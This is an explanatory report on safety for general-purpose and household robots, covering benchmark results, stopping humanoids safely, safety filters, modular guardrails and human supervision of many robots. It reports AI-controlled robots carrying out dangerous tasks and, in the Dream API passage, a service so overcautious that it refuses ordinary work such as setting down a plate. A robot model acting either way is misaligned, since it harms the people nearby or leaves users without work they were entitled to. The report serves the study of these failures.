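GPT-6 Astra looks safer in RoboRisk than in the tests by Leet and colleagues. It caused harm in 31 of 276 simulated runs, 87 of which involved tasks it should have refused. Even if all 31 harmful runs were among those 87, it would have avoided harm in almost two thirds of them. In Leet and colleagues' tests on real robot arms, it hardly ever refused to put the power bank in water. The two sets of tests differed in their wording, objects, scoring and the software around the model. On tasks the model should refuse, RoboRisk gives credit for any run without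 harm, even if the robot was just too clumsy to cause it. A model's safety score may therefore not apply to another robot that uses the same model.

A robot can also have a low harm rate because it does very little. RoboRisk tested a commercial robot-control service called the Dream API on 13 adapted tasks in simulation. The service caused no harm in 39 runs, but it was safe and successful in only 28.2 percent of them. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it wouldn't even put down a plate safely. Another service, RoboAPI, caused harm in 59 percent of its runs and completed none safely.

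Simulation did not predict how the robot would behave near people. One physical task required it to move a cleaver around a person's hand, and another required it to pass someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely. In many runs, the robot never started the required movement, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined in similar simulated scenes. The robot was more cautious than the simulated tests suggested, but a manufacturer who relied on those tests would still have misjudged its behavior near people.

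Part of the harm that GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 caused came from unstable motion rather than bad decisions, so a perfect score on ASIMOV's questions would not have prevented it. Both models struck the tabletop during physical trials, and Grok 4.7 also hit the camera on the robot's wrist.

Tsai and colleagues describe how a robot could understand a request, see the objects and move smoothly, and still cause damage. In their example, the robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps clear of the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. The robot can pass a collision check because the check doesn't cover the cord. Tsai and colleagues propose testing this with pairs of trials that use the same lamp, pitcher and instruction, and differ only in whether the cord can pull the pitcher. A robot that behaves identically in both trials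 has not taken the cord into account.

### Does a more capable robot act more safely?

Zhang and colleagues found a simple relationship that helps to answer this. Let *F* be the share of tasks for which a model produces a workable plan, and *A* the share in which it avoids danger, whether or not the plan works. The share of tasks with a plan that is both workable and safe is then approximately:

*S* = *F* × *A*

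The share of workable but dangerous plans is therefore about *F* × (1 − *A*). Suppose a model avoids danger half the time, and better training raises its share of workable plans from 20 to 90 percent. Its safe, workable plans and its dangerous, workable plans both rise from 10 to 45 percent of tasks. The increase in safe plans alone would look like a large gain in safety, but the old model's dangerous plans failed more often, which prevented some of the harm.

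As open-source models grew, their planning improved much more than their ability to avoid danger. From the smallest Llama model in the study to one more than 100 times its size, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5 to 52.5 percent, while avoidance of danger rose only from 41.4 to 52 percent. Three commercial reasoning models scored 71 to 81 percent on avoiding danger, so models can learn to do it more reliably. Open-source models didn't reach that level through size alone or through added reasoning. The companies don't publish enough about their training to show what made the difference.

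Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in models that move a robot directly. *HazardArena* pairs each dangerous scene with a safe one that requires nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a stovetop in the dangerous one. The researchers trained four vision-language-action models on safe examples only, then tested an early and a final version of each on both scenes.

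As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also carried out more of the dangerous ones. On a pair of tasks that involved pouring liquid near electronics, the model π0's success rate rose from 0 to 24 percent in the safe scene and from 0 to 18 percent in the dangerous one. The early version had caused no harm there because it couldn't pour. The effect also appeared when π0 controlled a physical arm. The researchers then added examples of refusal to the training, but when the safe and dangerous scenes looked or sounded alike, the models tended to rely on superficial cues instead of recognising the danger.

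RoboRisk seems to contradict this, because the most capable models it tested caused the least harm. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of harm involved. Better control should reduce clumsy accidents such as collisions and knocked-over cups, which weak models in RoboRisk caused often. But it also makes a robot more likely to succeed when it tries to put a phone in water, so greater skill will reduce harm from bad decisions only if judgement improves as well. Judgement may well have improved along with skill in GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

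Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 reviews a robot's reasoning as the robot works. Google DeepMind reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33 percent with obstacles nearby and 43 percent with people nearby, according to Infobae. Because this measure combines safety with task completion, it can rise when fewer runs cause harm, when fewer are left unfinished, or both. Working out how much safer the robot became would require the number of harmful runs before and after.

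### Does broad training help when conditions change?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* scores how far robots progressed through tasks under different kinds of change. The model scored 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 with new tasks and 0.54 when the movements had to change. It did better than two related models in all five categories. Broader training may be the reason, though the models also differed in other ways.

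Performance fell only slightly with a new tablecloth or different lighting, which is encouraging for household use. It fell more when the robot had to make new movements. This is concerning because a general-purpose robot will often have to handle an object in a way it hasn't practised.

*LEASH* cites a more direct comparison, in which NVIDIA tested GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, against π0.5, a model built for robots, on a set of simulated tasks called RoboLab-120. GPT-6 Astra had a much higher success rate, but each of its responses took about 285 times as long. A robot that waits for a slow answer may act on an outdated image of the room, and someone could have since put a hand on a table that was empty in the image.

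RoboDojo includes 12 tasks for measuring robustness more carefully. A robot attempts each task 25 times under standard conditions and 25 times with changed backgrounds, clutter, objects and lighting. A fall from 20 successes to 15 on a single task could easily be chance, but a fall from 240 to 180 across all 12 would be convincing evidence that the changes had made the robot less reliable. The same design could test safety if researchers put a hazard in both sets of scenes and counted harmful runs.

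Developers may also have to give up some reliability to build robots that can do many tasks. Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers must choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks, according to UA.News. One way to favor accuracy is to give a robot extra training for one job, like the weeks of preparation for the Mercedes-Benz plants.

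Zhang and colleagues found that a longer list of actions can make planning less safe. They gave seven models between 2 and 64 extra actions that were irrelevant to the task and didn't change its dangers. Workable plans fell by 21 percent, avoidance of danger by 17.3 percent, and plans that were both workable and safe by 37.9 percent. A household robot with hundreds of skills would give its planner such a list for every task. Developers could try listing only the skills a task seems to need, if the shorter list still includes the safe option, such as opening a drawer to put away a knife.

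## Why is stopping the robot not always safe, and what can automatic safeguards do?

Tests before sale will miss some dangers, so a general-purpose robot also needs runtime safeguards, mechanisms that check, alter or block its actions while it works. The simplest is a button that cuts the power. When the power is cut, a fixed welding arm brakes and holds still, and it stays harmless without electricity or software. But a two-legged robot relies on active balance, the continuous powered control that keeps it upright, so it falls if it loses power in mid-stride.

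*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the "fail-passive gap". Locking the joints doesn't close the gap. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) warns that engineers must generally assume a humanoid with all its joints locked is unstable and may topple.

The same study puts the average humanoid at 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres. If its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, roughly the distance from hip height to the floor, the fall releases:

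energy = mass × gravity × height = 66 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 580 joules

A 10-kilogram weight would have to drop almost 6 metres to release as much energy. If the robot topples stiffly, like a pole, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. The floor and the robot's frame absorb some of the energy, so a person underneath wouldn't take all of it. But the heaviest humanoids, at close to 200 pounds, would release about 800 joules, and any of them could pin a toddler or a pet.

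Stopping a robot that can't fall can still be unsafe if it is holding something. Cutting the power may loosen its grip, and an abrupt stop can throw hot soup out of a pot.

### Stopping on two legs

The alternative to cutting the power is to bring the robot to a standstill with its motors on. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, built a small work cell around a Unitree G1 that picks up and moves a one-inch cube. If somebody crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless command and the robot halts standing up. It also halts if it loses contact with the controller. The researchers broke the connection in four different ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. (Twelve trials without a fall are still compatible with a fall rate of up to about 22 percent.)

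The halt itself takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, depending partly on where the robot is in its step. It can slow quickly with both feet down, but if one foot is in the air, it has to place that foot first, and stopping too hard can make it fall. Including delays from the sensors and the radio link, stopping can take up to about 1.1 seconds. The usual formula for placing a light curtain assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain has to be at least 1.6 × 1.1 ≈ 1.8 metres from the robot. That is a lot of space for a cell that measures 3 by 1.5 metres, and the distance needs to be greater if the robot is walking towards the person.

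Engineers can calculate how reliable a conventional emergency stop is. In a Siemens example, two switches cut the power, and the chance that they fail dangerously is about 1.45 in a billion per hour. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for the G1's balance software, which must keep working during the stop and for as long as the robot stands afterwards. They could assess the light curtain and the safety controller by established methods, but not the robot's response.

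Other researchers are trying to predict whether a stop will succeed. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping controller for the G1, together with two estimates of its chance of success. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates are favourable. Otherwise its joints only resist movement, and it sinks or falls to the ground. In simulation, the controller stopped the robot upright in 96.4 percent of 179,650 attempts starting from poses in recordings of human movement. The controller became unreliable at speeds of about 2 to 3 metres per second.

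The estimates approved 3.89 percent of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78 percent of the stops they approved would have worked. Together, these figures imply that the robot would also reject about a third of the stops that would have worked, and go down when it could have stayed up.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied a G1 humanoid that took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. An emergency stop was riskiest while the robot was picking up or placing the object, not while it was walking. The stopping controller moved the arms to a standard pose without accounting for nearby objects, so the upper body could hit something while the feet stayed still. In five new runs on the physical robot, a learned monitor identified 94.1 percent of the states in which a stop would be unsafe. But it identified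 only 70 percent of the safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every warning would often stop unnecessarily. In simulation, the monitor also did worse when the floor had more grip, because the robot tended to trip over its own feet as it braked.

With a more cautious setting, the monitor caught over 99 percent of unsafe states in simulation, and Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies SIL 2, an industrial reliability level. That seems too generous, because SILs are based on the chance of a dangerous failure per hour, which can't be inferred from the share of test states a monitor classifies correctly. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, conclude that the monitor can reduce the risk but can't support certification by itself.

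### Falling better, or not at all

Software can't prevent every fall, so designers also try to make falls less harmful. The German company Neura Robotics makes a 176-pound humanoid called 4NE1. If one of its knees stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, the company's founder told the Wall Street Journal in the article that Mint republished. The robot's weight still comes down, but over a much smaller area than if it toppled. A rigid robot 163 centimetres tall that could topple in any direction threatens a circle of about 8 square metres.

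Prather and Keller use such a circle as an example of a protective zone. When somebody enters it, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and take a pose from which it would fall away from the person if the power failed. This works for one person, but with people on both sides there may be no safe direction to fall.

Protecting bystanders can also conflict with protecting the robot. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that takes over a G1 once a fall is unavoidable and moves its body to limit damage to the robot. A movement that spares an expensive sensor could swing an arm into somebody. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, proposes a separate trained controller to get the robot up after a fall, followed by a decision on whether to restart the task, resume it or make a new plan. In a home, the robot should also check that nobody is underneath it before it moves.

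Wheels remove most of the risk of falling. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder says the robot "will not fall", but wheels can't climb ordinary stairs. Another company, Cobot, also uses wheels and limits its robots to walking speed and a modest grip, which reduces the energy of a collision. Soft coverings could help too, but Prather and Keller found hard shells on all the humanoids they surveyed except those made by 1X and Clone. A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that balance actively.

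### When a safeguard no longer fits the situation

A robot that never falls can still have the wrong safeguard for what it is doing. Tsai and colleagues name two properties that a safeguard can lose. It has validity if the limits it enforces still express the right safety requirement in the current situation, and viability if the robot still has a way to meet that requirement.

The lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher is a problem of validity, because the safeguard only keeps the robot's arm away from the pitcher, and moving the lamp could still pull the pitcher off the table. If the camera can't see whether the cord passes through the pitcher's handle, the robot should look from another angle or ask somebody before it moves the lamp.

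Earlier events can also make a limit wrong. In another of Tsai and colleagues' examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later its owner asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task log may list it as clean, but it may still have paint on it. Tsai and colleagues would keep the ban on using the cloth until the robot has checked it.

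Cancelling a delivery doesn't make a robot safe if it is holding a full container of water. The robot must still avoid spilling on anyone, so it has to hold the container level, find a clear surface and set it down there. If somebody steps into its path first, a stop that would be safe with an empty container may throw water over them.

Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the liquid tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, the stop lasted 0.87 seconds and the tilt was only 5.3 degrees. For a hand moving at 1 metre per second and slowing steadily, the gentler stop needs about 7 centimetres more stopping distance. If a safeguard begins the stop too late, the result will be a collision, a spill or both.

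Tsai and colleagues argue that better perception, memory and control are necessary but won't remove the need for special safeguards, because every robot eventually reaches the limit of its ability. A robot that can't get a hot drink to its owner may still be able to put the drink down safely, and designers should treat that as a goal of its own. The argument is persuasive, though the household cases are thought experiments and don't show how often robots get into such trouble.

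### How a safety filter works

Stopping interrupts the whole task. A safety filter corrects single commands instead. It sits between the software that proposes a movement and the motors, and most of the time it changes nothing. One common kind works like this:

1. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x*, such as its position. The function is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.
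2. The robot's planner proposes a command, *u*₀.
3. The filter calculates how fast *h* would fall if the robot carried out that command.
4. If *h* would fall too fast, the filter substitutes the command *u* that is closest to *u*₀ and keeps the fall within the limit.

The filter picks the *u* that minimizes ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² while keeping d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*. The number *α* sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary.

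Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still, so *h* is the distance between them minus 1 metre. With *α* = 0.25 per second, the robot may approach at no more than a quarter of *h* each second. The table shows what happens if the planner keeps commanding a speed of 0.4 metres per second straight towards the person.

| Distance to the person | *h* | Fastest approach allowed | What the robot does |
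|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 | 0.75 m/s | Approaches at 0.4 m/s, as planned |
| 2 m | 1 | 0.25 m/s | Slows to 0.25 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 | 0.05 m/s | Creeps forward at 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 | Stops |
| 0.8 m | −0.2 | None | Backs away at 0.05 m/s |

The last row applies if the person steps closer. A command to move sideways hardly changes the distance, so the filter barely changes it. The filter works without information about why the robot is moving, which makes it well suited to a machine with many tasks. It needs correct measurements, an accurate model of how commands move the robot, and at least one command that satisfies the limit. For a slow wheeled robot and a person who stays put, standing still satisfies it. A humanoid running at 3 metres per second can't stop at once, so the filter would have to act well before the robot reached the boundary.

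Suppose the rule is "do not mix these cleaners". Somebody has to write *h*, and distance is a poor measure of whether the cleaners will mix. If *h* is the distance between the bleach bottle and the ammonia bottle minus half a metre, the filter will prevent the robot from putting the two closed bottles on the same shelf. But it will allow the robot to pour ammonia into a bucket that still contains bleach, as long as the bleach bottle is across the room.

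A better function would have to include the contents of every bucket, cloth and drain, most of which cameras can't measure. It would also have to fall gradually as the danger grew, because if *h* jumps from safe to unsafe when the liquids touch, the filter can't act before they do. And this would cover just one pair of chemicals. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely hard to define a state that captures both the geometry of a scene and its meaning.

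Some dangers that depend on meaning can be described geometrically once a person or a model has identified them. Tsai and colleagues cite a filter that put different limits on a robot arm carrying a cup of water than on one carrying a dry sponge. The same approach prevented the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave.

### Limits drawn from what the robot sees

CORE, a system for mobile robots presented in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), is meant to find such limits without a person's help. It uses a vision-language model to pick out what matters for safety in the camera image and to label each item with one of four spatial terms, "on", "near", "around" or "between". The model should mark the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe, for example, or the space between traffic cones in a row.

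Another model then locates these things in the image, and CORE uses depth measurements to place them on a floor map with 20-centimetre squares. CORE sets *h* to the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area, negative if the robot is outside it. It then uses a filter like the one above.

Ravichandran and colleagues first ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the planner steered the robot somewhere it shouldn't go. CORE handled 95 percent of the trials correctly. A filter that only avoided obstacles handled 50 percent correctly, because it let the robot complete every safe task and prevented none of the unsafe ones. A version whose rules a language model had written beforehand prevented about one unsafe task in six.

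They then tested CORE on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 26 of 30 runs. In one of the four failures, the vision-language model set too strict a rule and blocked a safe route. In the other three, CORE misidentified something or put a boundary in the wrong place. None of the four occurred because the filter failed to enforce a correct boundary.

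The result supports using filters for the last step, but it also shows that safety depends heavily on the earlier steps. Two of the 15 runs with an unsafe task failed, which is consistent with a true failure rate of 2 to 40 percent. Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that 90 percent of trips will be safe, provided their estimate of how often CORE detects hazards is right. A household robot that made 50 trips a day past hazards could meet that guarantee and still make five unsafe trips a day.

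The vision-language model took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers about 2 metres in that time. In both of the simulated trials that failed because of a misunderstanding, the model produced the right rule too late. A smaller version of the model answered in 2.2 seconds but identified only 67 percent of the unsafe areas in a set of test images, compared with 85 percent for the larger one. Newer models will probably be faster and more accurate. A delay of several seconds may be acceptable when the robot has to respond to a wet-floor sign, but not when a child runs into the room.

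Tsai and colleagues discuss pairing a fast layer that reacts at once with a slower model that interprets the scene. The fast layer then needs the relevant facts in advance, for example that the pot is full.

CORE also limits only where the robot goes. It could keep a robot off a wet floor, but it cannot be used to limit what the robot pours into a bucket.

### One model or separate safeguards?

A developer could instead train the robot's main model to behave safely and leave out separate safeguards. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, accept that such training improves typical behaviour, but object that nothing would then stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. The model may meet a hazard unlike anything in its training, and catastrophic failures are rare in training data because they are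 rare in real life.

They propose a monitoring layer that follows the robot's perception, planning and control, with two gates that can intervene. The decision gate checks the plan. If the plan is to pour ammonia into a bucket of bleach, this gate should reject it and make the robot plan again. The action gate checks each motor command and could include a safety filter that slows the arm near a person. Engineers can test and update each part separately, and the main model can't bypass them.

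Kim and colleagues argue that no single safeguard is enough. A filter on movements can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, while a model that judges plans is too slow to prevent a collision and may itself produce false information. These are good reasons to use several safeguards, but one won't necessarily catch what another misses. Suppose the robot's model and the decision gate each miss one hazard in ten. Together they miss one in 100 if their errors are unrelated, but still one in ten if both fail in the same scenes.

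The parts are quite likely to make the same mistakes when they use the same camera images or similar models. Tsai and colleagues point out that a planner, a monitor and a controller may all work as designed while relying on the same outdated picture of the room. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. For example, an abrupt stop can protect the arm but leave the lamp cord pulling on the pitcher. Sinha and colleagues add that differences in timing or representation between modules can cause dangerous behaviour that no module would produce alone.

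They also raise the more basic difficulty that the safeguards may themselves need to be "safety generalists". The decision gate needs information about bleach and ammonia to reject the plan to mix cleaners. It also needs information about hot pans, allergies, medicines and everything else the robot might encounter. A safeguard that covers this much could be as large as the robot's own model and just as hard to test.

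This objection applies strongly to the decision gate but only weakly to the action gate, which doesn't need to understand the task. Even the decision gate's task is easier than the robot's in one respect, because the gate can recognise a dangerous plan without being able to carry out a safe one. Farag and colleagues found that language models are better at recognising hazards than at planning around them, which gives some support for a separate check. The gate can also refuse when in doubt or hand control to a person, though refusing too often makes the robot useless.

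Researchers could compare the two approaches by building one robot with extra safety training and another with a separate decision gate, using the same amount of computing for each. They would give both robots the same unfamiliar hazards and count harmful runs and needless refusals. Recording how often the gate and the main model miss the same hazard would be just as useful, because the gate adds less when their misses overlap more.

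Industry is moving towards separate safeguards. Nvidia is adapting Halos, its safety system for self-driving cars, to humanoids. Halos combines the robot's own sensors with others installed around it, so that if one part gets a situation wrong, another can override it, according to Business Report's summary of a Bloomberg article. External cameras are easier to install in a warehouse than in somebody's home. Halos also includes simulation before release and monitoring afterwards.

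Amit Goel, a senior director at Nvidia, told the Wall Street Journal that the robot's "safety brain" and its "functional brain" need to communicate often and share much more context. That would help the safety brain detect when a knife or a full pot is dangerous. But the more information it takes from the functional brain, the more likely it is to repeat the same mistakes. Nvidia's system stops the robot when conditions are unsafe, so on a two-legged robot it also depends on the robot being able to stop without falling.

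## How can people supervise a robot that does many tasks?

When an automatic safeguard can't determine whether an action is safe, it can hand the decision to a person. That person needs enough information, time and attention to decide well.

### Four ways to supervise one meal

Suppose a household robot is making noodles for a child with a peanut allergy. The job takes half an hour and has 40 steps. A jar of brown sauce in the kitchen contains peanuts, but its label faces the wall. Somebody also dipped the wooden spoon in peanut butter that morning, wiped it and put it back in the drawer.

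A parent could approve every step. The robot announces "add two spoons of brown sauce" and waits for a yes. At ten seconds a step, the approvals take only about seven minutes, but they are spread over the whole half hour, so the parent can't do much else. A parent who knows the sauce will reject that step, but will probably approve "stir with the wooden spoon" because they can't tell from those words where the spoon has been. This also requires a robot that plans in words, which a plain vision-language-action model doesn't do.

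Watching and intervening lets the robot work without pauses, but the parent has to watch the pan, recognise the jar and react in the second or two before the sauce goes in. A late reaction ruins the noodles but doesn't hurt the child, as long as somebody throws them away. If the robot makes a mistake with hot oil, a late reaction may lead to a burn.

A parent who only answers the robot's questions can leave the kitchen. The robot might ask whether the sauce contains peanuts because it can't see the label. The parent has to be reachable and work out what the robot is doing before answering. But the robot now decides what gets the parent's attention. It has no reason to doubt a spoon that looks clean, so it never asks whether the spoon is clean, even if it isn't.

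Reviewing the robot's work afterwards takes the least time, since the parent can skim a log or a speeded-up video. But if the child has an allergy, the parent has to do the review before the child eats. A review the next morning could only keep the robot from using the same jar again, and the parent might miss the problem if the log lists the ingredient as "brown sauce".

The spoon gets past all four arrangements unless somebody remembers the peanut butter.

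A household could combine them by approving the ingredients, letting the robot ask questions while it cooks, and checking the jars before serving. GAO describes a similar mix for a firefighting robot, which would act alone on low-risk tasks and wait for an operator's decision on high-risk ones. For a general-purpose robot, somebody first has to sort the tasks by risk, and stirring a pan would probably count as low-risk.

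### How many robots can one person handle?

A parent supervises one robot, but a company with robots in thousands of homes would want each employee to supervise several. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots one person can supervise "fan-out" and give a simple way to estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

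robots per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it takes up 2 of every 22 minutes of a person's time, so one person can supervise at most 11 robots. If it works alone for 6 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, it takes up a third of the person's time, and the limit is 3 robots. A robot that somebody steers continuously works alone for almost no time, so the limit is one.

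*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in an early study of simulated search robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about 8 per person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites a limit of 8 to 12 robots per person. But for complex tasks, operators often can't directly control more than one robot at a time, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022).

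A wider range of tasks tends to shorten neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without human attention. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that crosses a field of rocks and trees and stops whenever it meets an obstacle. The denser the obstacles, the sooner it needs help. Unfamiliar objects and requests would similarly shorten a household robot's neglect time.

Interaction time also gets longer. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: finding the robot that needs help, understanding its situation, deciding what to do, and giving the command. They expect the second part to take longer when the robots' situations are more varied. Someone supervising 11 laundry robots sees a pile of laundry each time, but if the robots are frying fish, sorting pills and bathing a dog, the supervisor has to make sense of a different task with every switch.

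The estimate has a more serious weakness as a measure of safety. Neglect time measures how long a robot keeps making progress, and a robot stirring noodles with the contaminated spoon is still making progress. A safety version would have to measure how long the robot can work alone before it is likely to do something dangerous, which is much harder because such events are rare.

Laboratory measurements of neglect time can also be too optimistic. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and leaving it alone. The results were much longer than the times they saw in actual use, because people stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot to solve a problem. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a company could raise its robots' neglect time by slowing them down, though the robots would then get less done.

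### When several robots need help at once

The formula works only if the robots take turns asking for help. With 11 robots, the person has no spare time, so whenever two requests overlap, a robot has to wait. The table shows how long robots would wait if working and helping times varied randomly around their averages (exponentially distributed) and the person answered requests in the order they arrived.

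| Robots | Average time working alone | Average time to help | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 35% | 1 minute |
| 11 | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 79% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 60% | 2½ minutes |

A four-minute wait doesn't matter if the robot is folding towels, but it does if oil is heating on the stove. Real requests would probably bunch together more than random ones, because many families cook at six o'clock and a faulty update could confuse every robot on the same morning. If all 11 robots asked for help at once, the last would wait 20 minutes.

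A company could assign fewer robots to each supervisor, or have supervisors answer urgent requests first. The second option would require robots to judge urgency correctly, and a robot that hasn't recognised a danger will not mark its request as urgent.

### How can a robot decide when to ask?

Supervisors could handle more robots if the robots asked fewer unnecessary questions. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that defers to people too readily can overwhelm its operators and cause delays. One method they cite is KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper *Robots That Ask for Help*. A language model writes several possible next steps and scores each one. A statistical technique called conformal prediction then turns the scores into a shortlist. If the shortlist has only one step, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person.

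The technique sets the cut-off for the shortlist from practice situations. Suppose a developer wants the right step to be on the shortlist at least 90 percent of the time:

1. The developer collects 19 practice situations, and a person marks the right next step in each.
2. The model scores the possible steps, and the developer writes down the score it gave to each right one.
3. The second-lowest of these 19 scores becomes the cut-off. Say it is 0.25.
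4. In a new situation, every step that scores 0.25 or more goes on the shortlist.

Now the robot is making a sauce for the child, and the recipe calls for "nut butter". The model gives sunflower-seed butter a score of 0.55, peanut butter 0.30 and leaving it out 0.15. The first two scores reach the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the scores had been 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, it would have used the sunflower-seed butter without asking.

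If the new situation and the other 19 all come from the same source, the score of the new situation's right step is equally likely to be the lowest of the 20, the second-lowest, and so on. The right step misses the shortlist only if its score is one of the two lowest. That happens at most 2 times in 20, so the shortlist includes the right step at least 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, but poor scores make the shortlists longer, so the robot asks for help more often.

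But the guarantee holds only if the new situation comes from the same mix as the practice situations, and nobody knows that mix for a general-purpose robot. If the developer practised only in homes where nobody had allergies, the 90 percent doesn't apply to this kitchen.

The 90 percent is also an average across tasks, so the robot could shortlist the right step 99 percent of the time for laundry and far less often for tasks involving allergies. The right step has to be among those the model wrote, or the list needs a "none of these" option. The person also has to answer correctly.

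A model that is confidently wrong is especially dangerous. If it has learned that satay sauce is made from soy, it may give "add satay sauce" a score of 0.95, and the robot will add peanuts without asking. The guarantee allows this error as one of the 10 percent of misses. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that uncertainty alone probably won't reveal every dangerous situation.

A 10 percent miss rate is far too high for a meal with 40 steps. If each step had an independent 10 percent chance of a miss, only about 1.5 percent of meals would be free of misses. Developers can calibrate on whole meals instead, but then each practice example is a whole meal. A stricter target also needs more examples. Limiting misses to one in 1,000 takes at least 999 practice situations, and limiting them to one in a million takes at least 999,999. The cut-off usually falls as the target gets stricter,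 so the robot asks more questions and each person can supervise fewer robots.

Conformal prediction remains attractive because developers can add it to a large model with little extra computation. An older approach, which compares the answers of several separately trained models, takes too much computation at that size. As of 2026, Sinha and colleagues still list three unsolved problems: checking that a robot's confidence matches its accuracy in unfamiliar situations, identifying which uncertainty matters for the task, and deciding whether to ask, withdraw or explore. For known dangers, a household could require the robot to ask however confident it is, for example about every ingredient when a diner has an allergy.

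### Do supervisors stay alert?

A robot may wait for help because its supervisor is busy with another robot, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied these delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, using a simulation in which one operator controlled several identical drones. The number of drones one operator was predicted to handle fell by up to 67 percent when the prediction included waiting time. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of what was going on, not because they were busy with another drone.

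They also tested a highly automated system in which the operator dealt only with exceptions. This should have removed most of the waiting, but lapses in awareness still cut the predicted number of drones by 36 percent. Reductions of these sizes would bring the 11 robots in the earlier example down to 7, or to fewer than 4. The experiment is old and involved drones, so the exact percentages may not apply to household robots. But the drones were all of one kind, and keeping track of robots doing different jobs is probably harder.

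Supervisors can make mistakes even when they are alert. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites research that found switching between tasks increases errors and delays. It also describes a comparison of robot teams with and without human operators. The operators helped when they sent robots to areas worth covering or guided them over difficult ground, but some of their other interventions were unnecessary or made things worse.

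Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its abilities justify. People in Olsen and Wood's experiments did the opposite and stepped in too soon, but their robots were simple and visibly got stuck. People may overtrust humanoid robots. According to Liu and colleagues, human-like appearance and movement lead people to assume that a robot has understanding and social skills it may lack. A parent who tells a babysitter about a peanut allergy expects the babysitter to check the sauce. The parent may expect the same of a robot with a head and two hands, even if it has only stored the word "peanut".

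Experience can also make a supervisor too trusting. If a robot makes a dangerous mistake in one meal out of 1,000, someone who watches one meal a day will wait almost three years on average to see one, and most people would have stopped watching long before then.

A better robot may therefore be no safer overall. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake in one meal out of 100, and an attentive parent catches 90 percent of them, so one meal in 1,000 does harm. The next model makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the parent now catches only half. Harm still reaches the table once in 1,000 meals. (The catch rates are invented, but a company could measure real ones by having its robots make harmless mistakes on purpose, such as reaching for a jar marked as a test, and counting how many its supervisors stop.)

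### Remote operators in the home

The American company 1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot for household use that a person in a virtual-reality headset can control remotely. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a 2026 Czech article from SMARTmania, describes it as 168 centimetres tall, 30 kilograms and soft to the touch. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month to rent for at least six months, according to Fortune (2025). The first production robots went to 1X's employees, and some American customers were due to receive theirs by the end of 2026.

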